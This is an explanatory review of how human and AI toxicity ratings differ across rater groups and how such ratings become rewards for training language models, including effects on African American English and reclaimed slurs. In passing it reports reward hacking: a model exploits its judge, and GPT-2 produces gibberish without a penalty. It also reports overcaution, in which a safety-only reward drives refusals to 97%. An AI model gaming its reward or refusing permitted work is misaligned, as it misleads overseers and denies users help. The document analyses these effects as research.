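*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared five language models with 112 of the people who rated the 350 DICES conversations. GPT-4's yes-or-no ratings correlated at 0.59 with the share of people who called a conversation unsafe, which was higher than the median individual rater's correlation (0.51) but lower than that of three random raters averaged together (0.72).

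GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most crowd raters had called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given innocuous-sounding advice on something like medicine or relationships. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most crowd raters had called safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had used a stereotype, sometimes a flattering one, or had answered a hateful statement neutrally instead of condemning it. A reward based on GPT-4 would therefore have enforced a stricter standard than the crowd's on prejudice and a looser one on advice.

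The researchers found no sign that GPT-4's ratings matched those of any of ten race and gender groups better or worse than those of random groups of the same size. But the results for the random groups varied so much that the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. For Latina raters, any correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 would have been consistent with chance.

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) used more data, about 220,000 ratings from five datasets, to test GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some earlier studies had found models' ratings closest to those of white people, and others to those of women or Asian Americans. In this study, the only difference that held in all five datasets was between white and Black raters. GPT-4o mini's correlations with white raters' average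 labels ranged from 0.47 to 0.80, and with Black raters' from 0.41 to 0.72.

Some of this gap may be due to the number of raters. In four of the datasets, only 4% to 13% of the raters were Black, so their average rating for a given text often comes from fewer people and is noisier, which lowers its correlation with the model's ratings. If any two members of a group correlate at 0.4, and a model correlates at 0.7 with the whole group's view, the model would correlate at 0.44 with one member's ratings and at 0.60 with the average of four. The model's correlations with two groups could therefore differ by that much even if the groups had identical views. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since in one dataset both models matched the few Hispanic raters slightly better than the white ones.

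Gender and ethnicity were also poor predictors of whether a model would match a particular person's rating. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction), they scored 0.015. Adding how divisive the text was, how strict the rater was and how closely that rater agreed with their own group raised the score to 0.213. The models matched strict raters more often than lenient ones.

In some newer projects, the human ratings are not independent of the model. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in South Asian languages, had 18 people check GPT-4o's verdicts using guidelines that mirrored the model's prompt. Their kappa of 0.64 shows that the people and the model applied the same rules similarly, but not that readers in South Asia would have chosen those rules. *AICompanionBench* (2026) had one person sort conversations with companion chatbots into safety categories, and that person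 agreed with a group of six models at a kappa of 0.59. The same person then revised the labels while able to see the models' answers, so any classifier tested against the final labels gets some credit for agreeing with those six models.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

If a model's default ratings don't represent the readers a developer cares about, the developer can try describing those readers in the prompt. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) compared prompts such as "You are a 45 year old man" with prompts containing placebo details, such as living in house number 5, because any extra sentence can change a model's answers. Gender, race and age noticeably influenced ratings of politeness and offensiveness, an effect earlier studies had not found.

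Giving a language model a persona may change its ratings without bringing them closer to those of the people the persona describes. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) compared eight LLM personas with the real raters of ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots. One real rater's answers were closest to those of "Sophia", a white woman, and the other seven resembled "Olivia", a white British woman, to varying degrees. None of the real raters resembled the other six personas. Classifiers trained on the personas' labels also did worse at predicting human labels. With only eight real raters, some personas may have had no counterpart in the dataset, so the mismatch doesn't prove that they misrepresent their groups.

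Movva and colleagues tested more directly whether GPT-4 could identify differences between groups of raters. They told it how the DICES ratings had been collected and asked which of two groups, such as white and Black raters, had rated a conversation as less safe. Its answers were unrelated to the actual differences. A model that can't predict which group would object more is unlikely to reproduce either group's ratings, though this was a 2024 model and a newer one might do better. Even an accurate persona would give only the group's average view, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that members of the same group differ widely.

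### Whether a model knows when people disagree

A model's confidence that a comment is toxic can mean its certainty about the majority label or its estimate of the share of people who would call the comment toxic. If that share is 60%, a model can be completely certain, and correct, that the majority label is "toxic". A reward based on the share needs the 60% figure, which that certainty doesn't provide.

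In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can estimate how human raters split, using ratings of hate speech on Gab, of emotions and of chatbot helpfulness. In one method, they asked a model what proportion of raters would say yes. In another, they asked it ten times for the most likely answer and counted the results. Asking for a proportion came closer to the human split in more than 90% of comparisons, but asking repeatedly was better for predicting the majority label.

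The researchers also compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason at length on problems with a single correct answer, such as mathematics. On texts that raters disagreed about, the reasoning versions estimated the split among human raters more accurately than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of the models' reasoning, the reasoning versions mostly treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat models said more about how people's backgrounds differ. Asking the chat models to reason briefly before answering improved their estimates.

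Even the best estimates were rough. On Gab posts where between a third and a half of raters had dissented from the majority, the most accurate language model was off by 17.0 percentage points on average. Answering "50%" every time would have been off by at most 16.7. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models weren't told that the researchers had picked out divisive posts, but it means that their estimates often failed to reflect how divided the raters were. On ordinary Gab posts, a small classifier trained on human ratings was off by 11.5 points, compared with 13.5 for the best language model.

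The training Lu and colleagues used to improve such estimates also depended on human ratings. Their models learned from sample explanations of disagreement, which GPT-4o wrote after being given the actual split in ratings for each text.

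## Training a language model against the reward

Once a developer has a classifier or an AI rater that scores text, training a language model against the score takes little code. But the training reinforces any text that scores well, including kinds of text that no human rater saw.

### An early system

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to continue passages without toxicity. Their reward came from a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. This gave them 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments. They left out the remaining 395,776 comments (22% of the dataset), which some raters, but fewer than half, had called toxic. A comment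 with a toxic share of 0.366, like the Chuckie line, would be among them.

Leaving out these comments makes the classifier stricter about contested text. Suppose a quarter of all people would call a certain kind of comment toxic, and four raters judge each one. None of the four calls the comment toxic in 32% of cases, one does in 42%, and two or more do in 26%. If the developer drops the middle group, 45% of the remaining comments are labeled toxic (26 out of 58), so the classifier learns a score of 0.45 for comments that only a quarter of people find toxic.

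In each round of training, GPT-2 received the beginning of a sentence from a web page and wrote up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The classifier then gave a positive reward for harmless text and a negative one for toxic text. The algorithm compared this reward with the one for the continuation GPT-2 would have produced by always choosing the most likely next token. It then raised the probability of continuations that earned a higher reward.

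From each reward, Faal and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r − β log(new probability / old probability)

Here r is the classifier's reward, and the two probabilities are the ones the trained and original models give the same continuation. If training has made a continuation ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. The researchers started β at 0.1. The program then raised it when the average log ratio was above a target of 18 and lowered it when the average was below, by at most 1% at a time. Spread over 20 tokens, a log ratio of 18 is 0.9 per token, so the trained model would typically make each token it writes about 2.5 times as likely as the original would.

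Without the penalty, GPT-2 produced gibberish. Given the opening "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being", it wrote "last change Whenever" and then repeated the fragment "prec" until it reached the length limit. The reward measured only toxicity, and raters would have had no reason to call this text toxic.

With the penalty, the text stayed readable and the toxicity scores fell sharply. The researchers had Perspective score 20 continuations of each of 4,000 openings. The chance that at least one of the 20 scored 0.5 or more fell from 70% to 4% for toxic openings and from 23% to 0.5% for harmless ones. But Perspective is not a very independent check on this system, because the people who rated Civil Comments worked under Perspective's guidelines. If both classifiers wrongly penalise the same phrase, a model that stops using it will appear to have improved.

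### How a small gap in scores becomes a large change in output

The penalty makes it possible to work out where training leads. The average of the log ratio over everything the new model writes is called the KL divergence, and training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence

The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another brings no gain, so r − β log(new/old) must have the same value for every reply. Solving for the new probability gives the formula. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, and researchers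 who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

For two replies A and B to the same prompt, the formula becomes

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B)/β)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two harmless replies, and the classifier scores them 0.40 and 0.10 for toxicity. If the reward is minus the score and β is 0.1, the odds of the first reply change by a factor of exp(−0.30/0.1), or about 0.05, so its probability drops from 50% to about 5%. Using one minus the score as the reward gives the same result, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the odds.

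Both scores are below 0.5, so a moderation filter with a cut-off at 0.5 would allow both replies, but training against the reward nearly eliminates the one with the higher toxicity score. The next table shows that reply's probability after training for other values of β and other gaps between the scores. Its probability before training is always 50%.

| β | Scores 0.30 apart | 0.05 apart | 0.01 apart |
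|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 38% | 48% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

If an AI rater's bias against the word "you" in news comments carried over to chatbot replies, it might produce a gap of about 0.05. At a β of 0.1, that gap would be a minor problem, but at 0.01 the model would almost stop using the reply that says "you".

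The make-up of the rater pool can have an even larger effect. In the earlier example, 30% of group A and 90% of group B called a sentence toxic. Suppose that the alternative is a sentence that half of each group finds toxic, that the original model is equally likely to write either, and that β is 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model writes the first sentence.

| Labels | Pool with 20% from group B | Pool with 50% from group B |
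|---|---|---|
| Toxic share | 69% | 27% |
| Majority of five raters | 81% | 14% |

The choice of pool decides which of the two sentences the model usually writes, and majority labels make the swing larger.

The original model's probabilities offer some protection. If it had been 99 times as likely to give the reply that scored 0.40 as the other reply, the reply that scored 0.40 would still have a probability of 83% after training with a β of 0.1. The formula also assumes unlimited training and a model that can adjust the probability of each reply separately. Real training stops earlier, and making one reply less likely also affects similar replies.

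That doesn't necessarily make the outcome milder. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a model can't represent the ideal mix of replies, a small β concentrates it on fewer and fewer high-reward outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a weak penalty, the optimum of the objective itself puts most of the probability on a few replies, so a better training algorithm wouldn't restore the variety.

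### Choosing the form of the reward

Developers can turn a classifier's output into a reward in several ways. Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a tutorial that uses open language models from 2021, takes its reward from a hate speech classifier with two outputs, "neutral" and "toxic". Hugging Face tried the probability of "neutral" and the logarithm of the toxicity score as the reward, but training went most smoothly with the raw "neutral" output, before conversion to a probability.

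Raw outputs have no upper limit, so they keep rewarding a model for making harmless text look even more harmless. If a classifier's raw output is the log-odds that a text is harmless, a fall in the toxicity score from 0.01 to 0.001 raises a reward of one minus the score by only 0.009, but raises the log-odds by 2.3. With a β of 0.1, the first reward multiplies the safer text's likelihood relative to the other by 1.09, and the second multiplies it by about ten billion. Human judgements provide hardly any basis for that difference, since even a panel of a hundred raters can't distinguish a toxic share of 0.01 from one of 0.001.

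In the tutorial, the average toxicity score on toxic prompts from Wikipedia discussions fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.170 to 0.151 for one with 6 billion. The second drop is smaller than its standard error (about 0.02, with 400 examples per model), so it may be due to chance. Hugging Face warns that toxicity classifiers are known to be biased and recommends checking the trained models for fairness and diversity before using them.

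Newer systems more often use a broader safety classifier, which covers content such as instructions for crimes as well as abusive language. If the reward measures only safety, a model can earn it by refusing to answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, with a reward of 1 if a safety classifier labeled both its reasoning and its answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. In the mode without visible reasoning, the share of responses that a different classifier labeled safe rose from 65% to 100%, while the refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%.

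The classifier has a third label, "controversial", for text that people may reasonably judge safe or unsafe depending on context or policy. This reward treated this label the same as "unsafe".

A second version of the reward added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. The refusal rate then fell to 5%, and the same classifier labeled 98% of responses safe. A large language model used as a second judge labeled only 87% safe.

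*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest form of reward, one minus a judge's probability of harm. The judge, a commercial product called Jev, reads the user's prompt along with the reply. In most runs, β is 0.001, a hundredth of Faal and colleagues' starting value. By the formula, even a gap of 0.01 in the judge's score would then be decisive, but training lasts only 300 steps and probably stops well before the model reaches that point.

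They also tried rounding the judge's probability, so that a reply earned 1 if its probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In both runs with this reward, the number of replies that another classifier rated harmful but the judge confidently rated safe rose. With the unrounded probability, the number fell in all 11 runs, though the drop wasn't statistically significant in four of them. With a rounded reward, a reply just under the cut-off earns as much as a completely harmless one, so training doesn't push the model to make such replies less harmful.

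Lee and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to each prompt (eight in their case). In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 0.60 and 0.90 become −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 0.899 and 0.900. When all the replies to a prompt are harmless, the division magnifies the small differences that remain, many of which come from noise or bias in the ratings. The exponential formula doesn't strictly apply here, because it assumes that training uses the unnormalized rewards.

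A reward can also include toxicity in a general judgement of quality, without scoring it separately. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model trained partly on a judge's comparison of each answer with a fixed reference answer. The judge considers nine attributes, including safety and tone, and gives one verdict. The developers collected new human ratings every two weeks to calibrate the judge, because a model under training can drift towards answers that the judge rates highly and people don't. In an early version, the model's quality scores rose and then collapsed as it exploited the judge.

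Five people rated each pair of answers, and the label was the mean of the three ratings that agreed most. If three people give a 4 and two give a 1, the label is 4, while the mean of all five is 2.8. This protects the label from careless raters, but it also discards the ratings of a minority who consistently disagree with the majority.

### Ratings from 1,095 people and seven models

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much several of these choices about ratings affect what a trained model writes, using the same set of ratings throughout. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person judged five chatbot replies on five qualities, including toxicity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

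The 1,761 replies all concerned gender and came from a 2023 chatbot without safety training. The researchers had instructed it to answer some prompts as a believer in patriarchy or a Republican voter, and others as an empathetic person. They defined toxicity as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups, without mentioning whether anyone would leave a discussion. Raters used a five-point scale to show how much they agreed that a reply was toxic. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed on about 85% of replies.

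The abstract reports that men rated replies "18% less toxic" than women did, based on an odds ratio of 0.82. If 40% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would. Country, age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Agreement among men was the same as among women, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 in both groups.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open language models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. For most of the experiments they used direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example consists of two replies, one of which raters preferred, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, compared with the original model. DPO follows from the same exponential formula. Solved for the reward, the formula reads

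r = β log(new probability / old probability) + a constant

so the language model's own probabilities take the place of a reward classifier. The researchers had GPT-4o mini score the trained models' toxicity from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over the seven models.

### Training on one group's ratings

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on an equal number of men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored 0.049 higher for that quality than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's. All three differences are statistically significant. No model changed significantly on the quality it was not trained on.

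Women's stricter ratings can't produce the first result on their own. DPO learns only which of two replies people prefer. If every man rated every reply one point less toxic than a woman would, the order of the replies would stay the same, and so would the preferences. Training against a reward classifier wouldn't change either, because a constant added to all rewards cancels out. The gap may arise because men rank some replies differently from women, or because they give more replies the same low rating, which leaves fewer clear preferences to learn from.

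The difference could also come from the particular people who took part. All seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings, so their agreement shows that the difference between those sets carries over to many models, but not that another 500 men and 500 women would produce the same difference. Training on ratings from random halves of the raters would have shown how large a gap to expect by chance. The risk is greatest for the comparison by ethnicity, because it included only 138 Black participants, who could have contributed at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

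The choice of judge also matters. If GPT-4o mini's standard of toxicity is closer to the women's, models trained on women's ratings will score better, though men reading the same outputs might find the other models less toxic. Two human experts checked 50 of the judge's scores and agreed with 85% of them on average, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. The check also does not show whether the judge's errors favour one group's standard.

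### Rating scales

The researchers also compared five-point toxicity ratings with coarser versions. Training on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, the three-point version by 0.225, and the yes-or-no version by 0.198. They conclude that finer scales work better. The five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than the yes-or-no version.

However, nobody answered on the coarser scales. The researchers created them by merging "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and for the yes-or-no version they also dropped the neutral ratings. Merging creates ties, and a tie gives DPO no preferred reply, so the coarser versions probably contained fewer usable examples. People might also have answered differently if they had been asked a yes-or-no question. It is also puzzling that the paper gives almost the same p-value,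 0.014, for the gap between five points and two as for the gap between five and three, since the second gap is less than half as large.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

The experiment most directly relevant to toxicity labels compared five ways of handling disagreement. The middle column shows how many ratings or labels each method had before the researchers formed pairs. The figure for full consensus follows from the rate of disagreement.

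| Method | Ratings or labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Mean rating | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rating picked at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 250 | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative, and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority views.

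Full consensus most likely did poorly because it discards about 85% of the replies, which leaves a much smaller dataset. Dataset size can't explain everything, because the mean did much better than the majority vote, and both give one label per reply. But the mean doesn't preserve disagreement either, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same mean as three ratings of 3.

Ties may explain the weak result with majority voting. With three raters and five options, often no two people choose the same one. If all options were equally popular, this would happen 48% of the time. The researchers broke such ties at random, so many of their "majority" labels were one person's rating. That would help explain why majority voting did hardly better than picking a rating at random. The mean uses every rating and averages out some of the noise. If so, keeping all the ratings helped because it kept more information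 about each reply's typical rating, whether or not that included minority views.

Separate ratings and the mean performed almost equally well, which also fits the theory for classifiers, where training on single ratings and training on their average both push the classifier toward the same score. The experiment gives developers a good practical reason to avoid majority votes on five-point scales with three raters. It is weaker evidence about yes-or-no labels, where three raters always produce a majority.

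All these comparisons count a larger drop in toxicity as a better result, which makes GPT-4o mini's standard the goal and the human ratings a means of reaching it. If the aim is to follow the raters, a model can also go too far by avoiding replies that most of them didn't object to. Judging that would require asking the raters what they think of the trained models' replies.

### From preference pairs to a reward classifier

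Only the last experiment used reinforcement learning. It trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, once with DPO and once with GRPO. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. GRPO managed 0.020 and 0.029. (DPO on toxicity alone did better still, with a drop of 0.243.)

For GRPO, the researchers turned human ratings into rewards, from 1.0 if a rater strongly disagreed that a reply was toxic to 0 if the rater strongly agreed. But GRPO needs a reward for every new reply the model writes during training, and people had rated only the 1,761 stored replies. The description of the method doesn't explain how new replies got their rewards. GRPO's weak result may reflect how new replies were rewarded more than the algorithm itself, so it isn't good evidence that reinforcement learning on a toxicity score works badly. Faal and colleagues greatly reduced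 toxicity that way, though with a much smaller model and a different judge.

DPO also avoids the problem that made GPT-2 write gibberish, because it learns from a fixed set of replies that people have read. A reward classifier has to score whatever the model generates, including text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The effects that Ali and colleagues measured could be larger or smaller if the labels were used to train a classifier that then supplied the reward. A direct test would be to train one classifier on each version of the labels, with equal numbers of examples, use each as a reward, and have both men and women rate the results.

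## Effects on dialect and on mentions of minority groups

Training against a toxicity reward can also change which varieties of English a model writes and which people it writes about. Perspective once gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English (AAE), the second sentence is an ordinary way of saying the first. If the reward were one minus the score, training with a β of 0.1 would reduce the probability of the second sentence relative to the first by a factor of about 7,000.

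The example comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which traced the problem to the labels in two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech classifiers. A program estimated each tweet's dialect from words typical of AAE or of white Americans' English. The estimated probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and at 0.35 with "abusive" in one of about 100,000. No single word was responsible for either correlation.

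Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. It also passed 7.9% of offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% in AAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes another study from 2019, by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, in which classifiers trained on five different sets of tweets all flagged AAE more often.

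These figures don't prove that raters misjudged AAE. The makers of the smaller collection had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, and 77% of the tweets they kept are labeled "offensive". Such a search may find AAE tweets mainly when they contain those terms, so a classifier could learn to link the dialect with toxicity even if every label were right. The gap was much smaller in a separate collection of tweets by people who had stated their race, where the same classifier gave Black authors' tweets an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors' tweets.

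### Telling raters about the dialect

Sap and colleagues isolated the raters' part in this by having three separate groups of crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another was also told that an AI system had classified the tweet as AAE, and the third was told that its author was probably Black. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

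| What raters saw | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the drops are significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Since the tweets were the same, part of the problem must come from how people rated them.

However, the two informed groups learned more than the dialect or race. Their instructions said that certain words, including a form of the n-word, are harmless in AAE or when Black people say them, and gave worked examples. The instructions also warned that workers whose answers differed a lot from what the researchers wanted might get less work. Some of the drop may therefore come from raters following a rule. The researchers also didn't ask AAE speakers which ratings were right, so we can't tell whether raters became better at recognising harmless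 AAE or just more lenient towards all of it. Raters' beliefs matter too, since conservative and traditionalist raters found AAE posts more offensive in the later study of 571 posts.

### Why reclaimed slurs need a speaker

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group have taken over to express friendship or pride. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) observes that outsiders can often quote or discuss a slur without giving offence, but that whether a use is harmful frequently depends on who is speaking. The same sentence can therefore be a greeting or an attack, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

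Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, measured how much the judgment of a post containing a slur depends on who wrote it. They recruited 21 people through professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and gave each person 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. For each post, raters said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. The researchers compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. The table shows the average gap between the two, where 0 is a perfect match.

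| Slur | Author in the group | Author outside it |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40, which fits raters' judgments when the author isn't Black but is far too high when the author is. Its scores for posts containing the homophobic f-word were far from raters' judgments whether or not the author belonged to the targeted group. One post used that word in its British slang sense of "cigarettes" to say that smoking 20 at once is insane, and Perspective's score was 0.70 higher than the share of raters who would report it.

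Raters still disagreed when they knew the author's group. Their agreement (alpha) did not exceed 0.33 on any question, and in interviews they connected their views to their own histories with the word. The averages also come from few people, only six for the n-word, and the researchers had picked posts that Detoxify scored as either highly toxic or harmless.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI systems, four of them built for moderation, and Perspective on the same 300 posts. The systems' kappa with the raters' majority view of whether a slur was reclaimed ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was below zero for nearly all of them. Chance and Chang conclude that no system reliably agrees with the community's judgement. But the raters' own alpha on that question was −0.025 for the n-word, so the raters hardly agreed on a judgement for a system to match.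 Disagreement among raters less easily explains the result for WildGuard, a moderation model that flagged every reclaimed use, although WildGuard was designed for requests to chatbots, not for social media posts. Most of the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Explaining reclamation in the prompt brought four systems closer to the raters' majority view and moved two further away. For ShieldGemma, one of the four that improved, the researchers amended the policy to say that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, which suggests that the change helped the model distinguish the two a little, although Chance and Chang call it a uniform shift that didn't help. The model also became more likely to miss real abuse.

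Another option is to predict the speaker's identity. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, combined a hate speech classifier with a model that predicted whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. On Italian and Spanish posts, the combination was statistically no better than a strong classifier without the identity prediction.

When a chatbot writes the text, we know who the speaker is. A 2021 DeepMind study argues that a language model has no identity, so reclaimed terms are not safe for it to use even where group members can, although this would be wrong for some applications. This argument seems right for a chatbot greeting somebody with the n-word. It doesn't cover quoting a lyric or explaining what a word means, and it gives no reason to penalise AAE without slurs, or the word "gay".

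### What detoxification did to earlier models

Two studies from 2021 tested what happens to dialect and mentions of minority groups when developers make a model less toxic. Neither used reinforcement learning, but both relied on the same kinds of labels and classifiers.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2, all based on Civil Comments:

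- further training on non-toxic comments
- a classifier that adjusts the model's internal state while it writes (a method called PPLM)
- a second, smaller language model that shifts the probability of each next word (GeDi)
- filtering, in which the model writes ten continuations and a classifier keeps the least toxic

The damage was measured by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as unsure about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. Because perplexity is a per-token average, an extra factor of two makes a 20-token tweet about a million times less likely.

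The AAE tweets came with versions in white-aligned English, so differences in subject can't explain the results for dialect. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on the white-aligned versions. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to nearly 400. Crowd workers compared the detoxified models' continuations with ordinary GPT-2's, using 50 openings in each dialect. All four methods made the text less toxic, but quality fell more after AAE openings, especially how well the text stayed on topic.

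Xu and colleagues blame the training data, in which AAE and mentions of minorities are correlated with toxic labels. This explanation is likely, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. Some of the damage could come from training on news comments, which may contain less AAE than Twitter does.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed web pages from its training data if Perspective scored them as toxic, filtered its output with a classifier trained on Civil Comments, and tried PPLM. The strictest data filter removed every page scoring above 0.05, which left 22% of the pages.

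They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (3.412 and 3.414). Afterwards, it did worse on the sentences about women. Among texts about ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Filtering also widened the existing gap in loss between AAE and white-aligned tweets.

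Loss can miss serious damage, as Welbl and colleagues prove for output filters. If a filter lets through every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−(ln ε)/n

per token. A filter that blocked 99 out of 100 texts about women would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.046 per token. The same reasoning applies to a model trained against a reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the best solution can make a 100-token text up to 22,000 times less likely relative to the original model, while the loss rises by at most 0.1 per token. A developer who wants to know whether a model still writes about gay people has to read what it writes.

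### When most alarms are false

Welbl and colleagues also had at least three people rate each sample. The raters confirmed that detoxification had reduced toxicity, but they often disagreed with Perspective about the texts it scored above 0.75. They found most of these high-scoring texts harmless when they came from strongly detoxified models. For the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

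This could have happened without Perspective getting worse. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If a tenth of a model's output is toxic, 18% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If detoxification cuts the toxic share of the output to 0.2%, false alarms make up 93%. Further training against the score would then mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

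Perspective and human raters also disagreed about dialect. For 22% of openings in AAE, Perspective scored at least one of the filtered model's 25 continuations above 0.5, compared with 14% of openings in white-aligned English. Human raters found the two sets of continuations about equally toxic, with average ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, though they saw only 100 samples of each.

### Dialect in general reward models

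Developers now train most chatbots with general reward models, which judge helpfulness as well as safety. Two recent studies tested how these models treat African American English and got different results, largely because they varied different factors.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used a set of rules to translate the prompts and replies into AAE, which they call African American Language. After translation, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored replies in standard English higher than the same replies in AAE, even when the prompt was in AAE.

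Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems, changing the dialect of the question but not the answer. Averaged over the models, answers to algorithm questions scored higher when the question was in standard English, and answers to logic and planning questions scored higher when it was in African American English. Mathematics showed no significant difference. Yang also had the models score single words or word fragments as answers to the question of what is "the greatest thing ever". Those found only in the dialect texts scored higher than those found only in the standard English texts.

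The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Study | What changes dialect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues | Prompt and reply, translated by rules | All 17 models favour standard English, by 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Mire and colleagues | Human-written texts, without a prompt | 6 models favour standard English, 9 favour AAE, 2 show no clear difference |
| Yang | The question only | Direction depends on the subject, at most 0.25 |
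| Yang | Single words or fragments | Dialect words score higher, by 0.27 on average |

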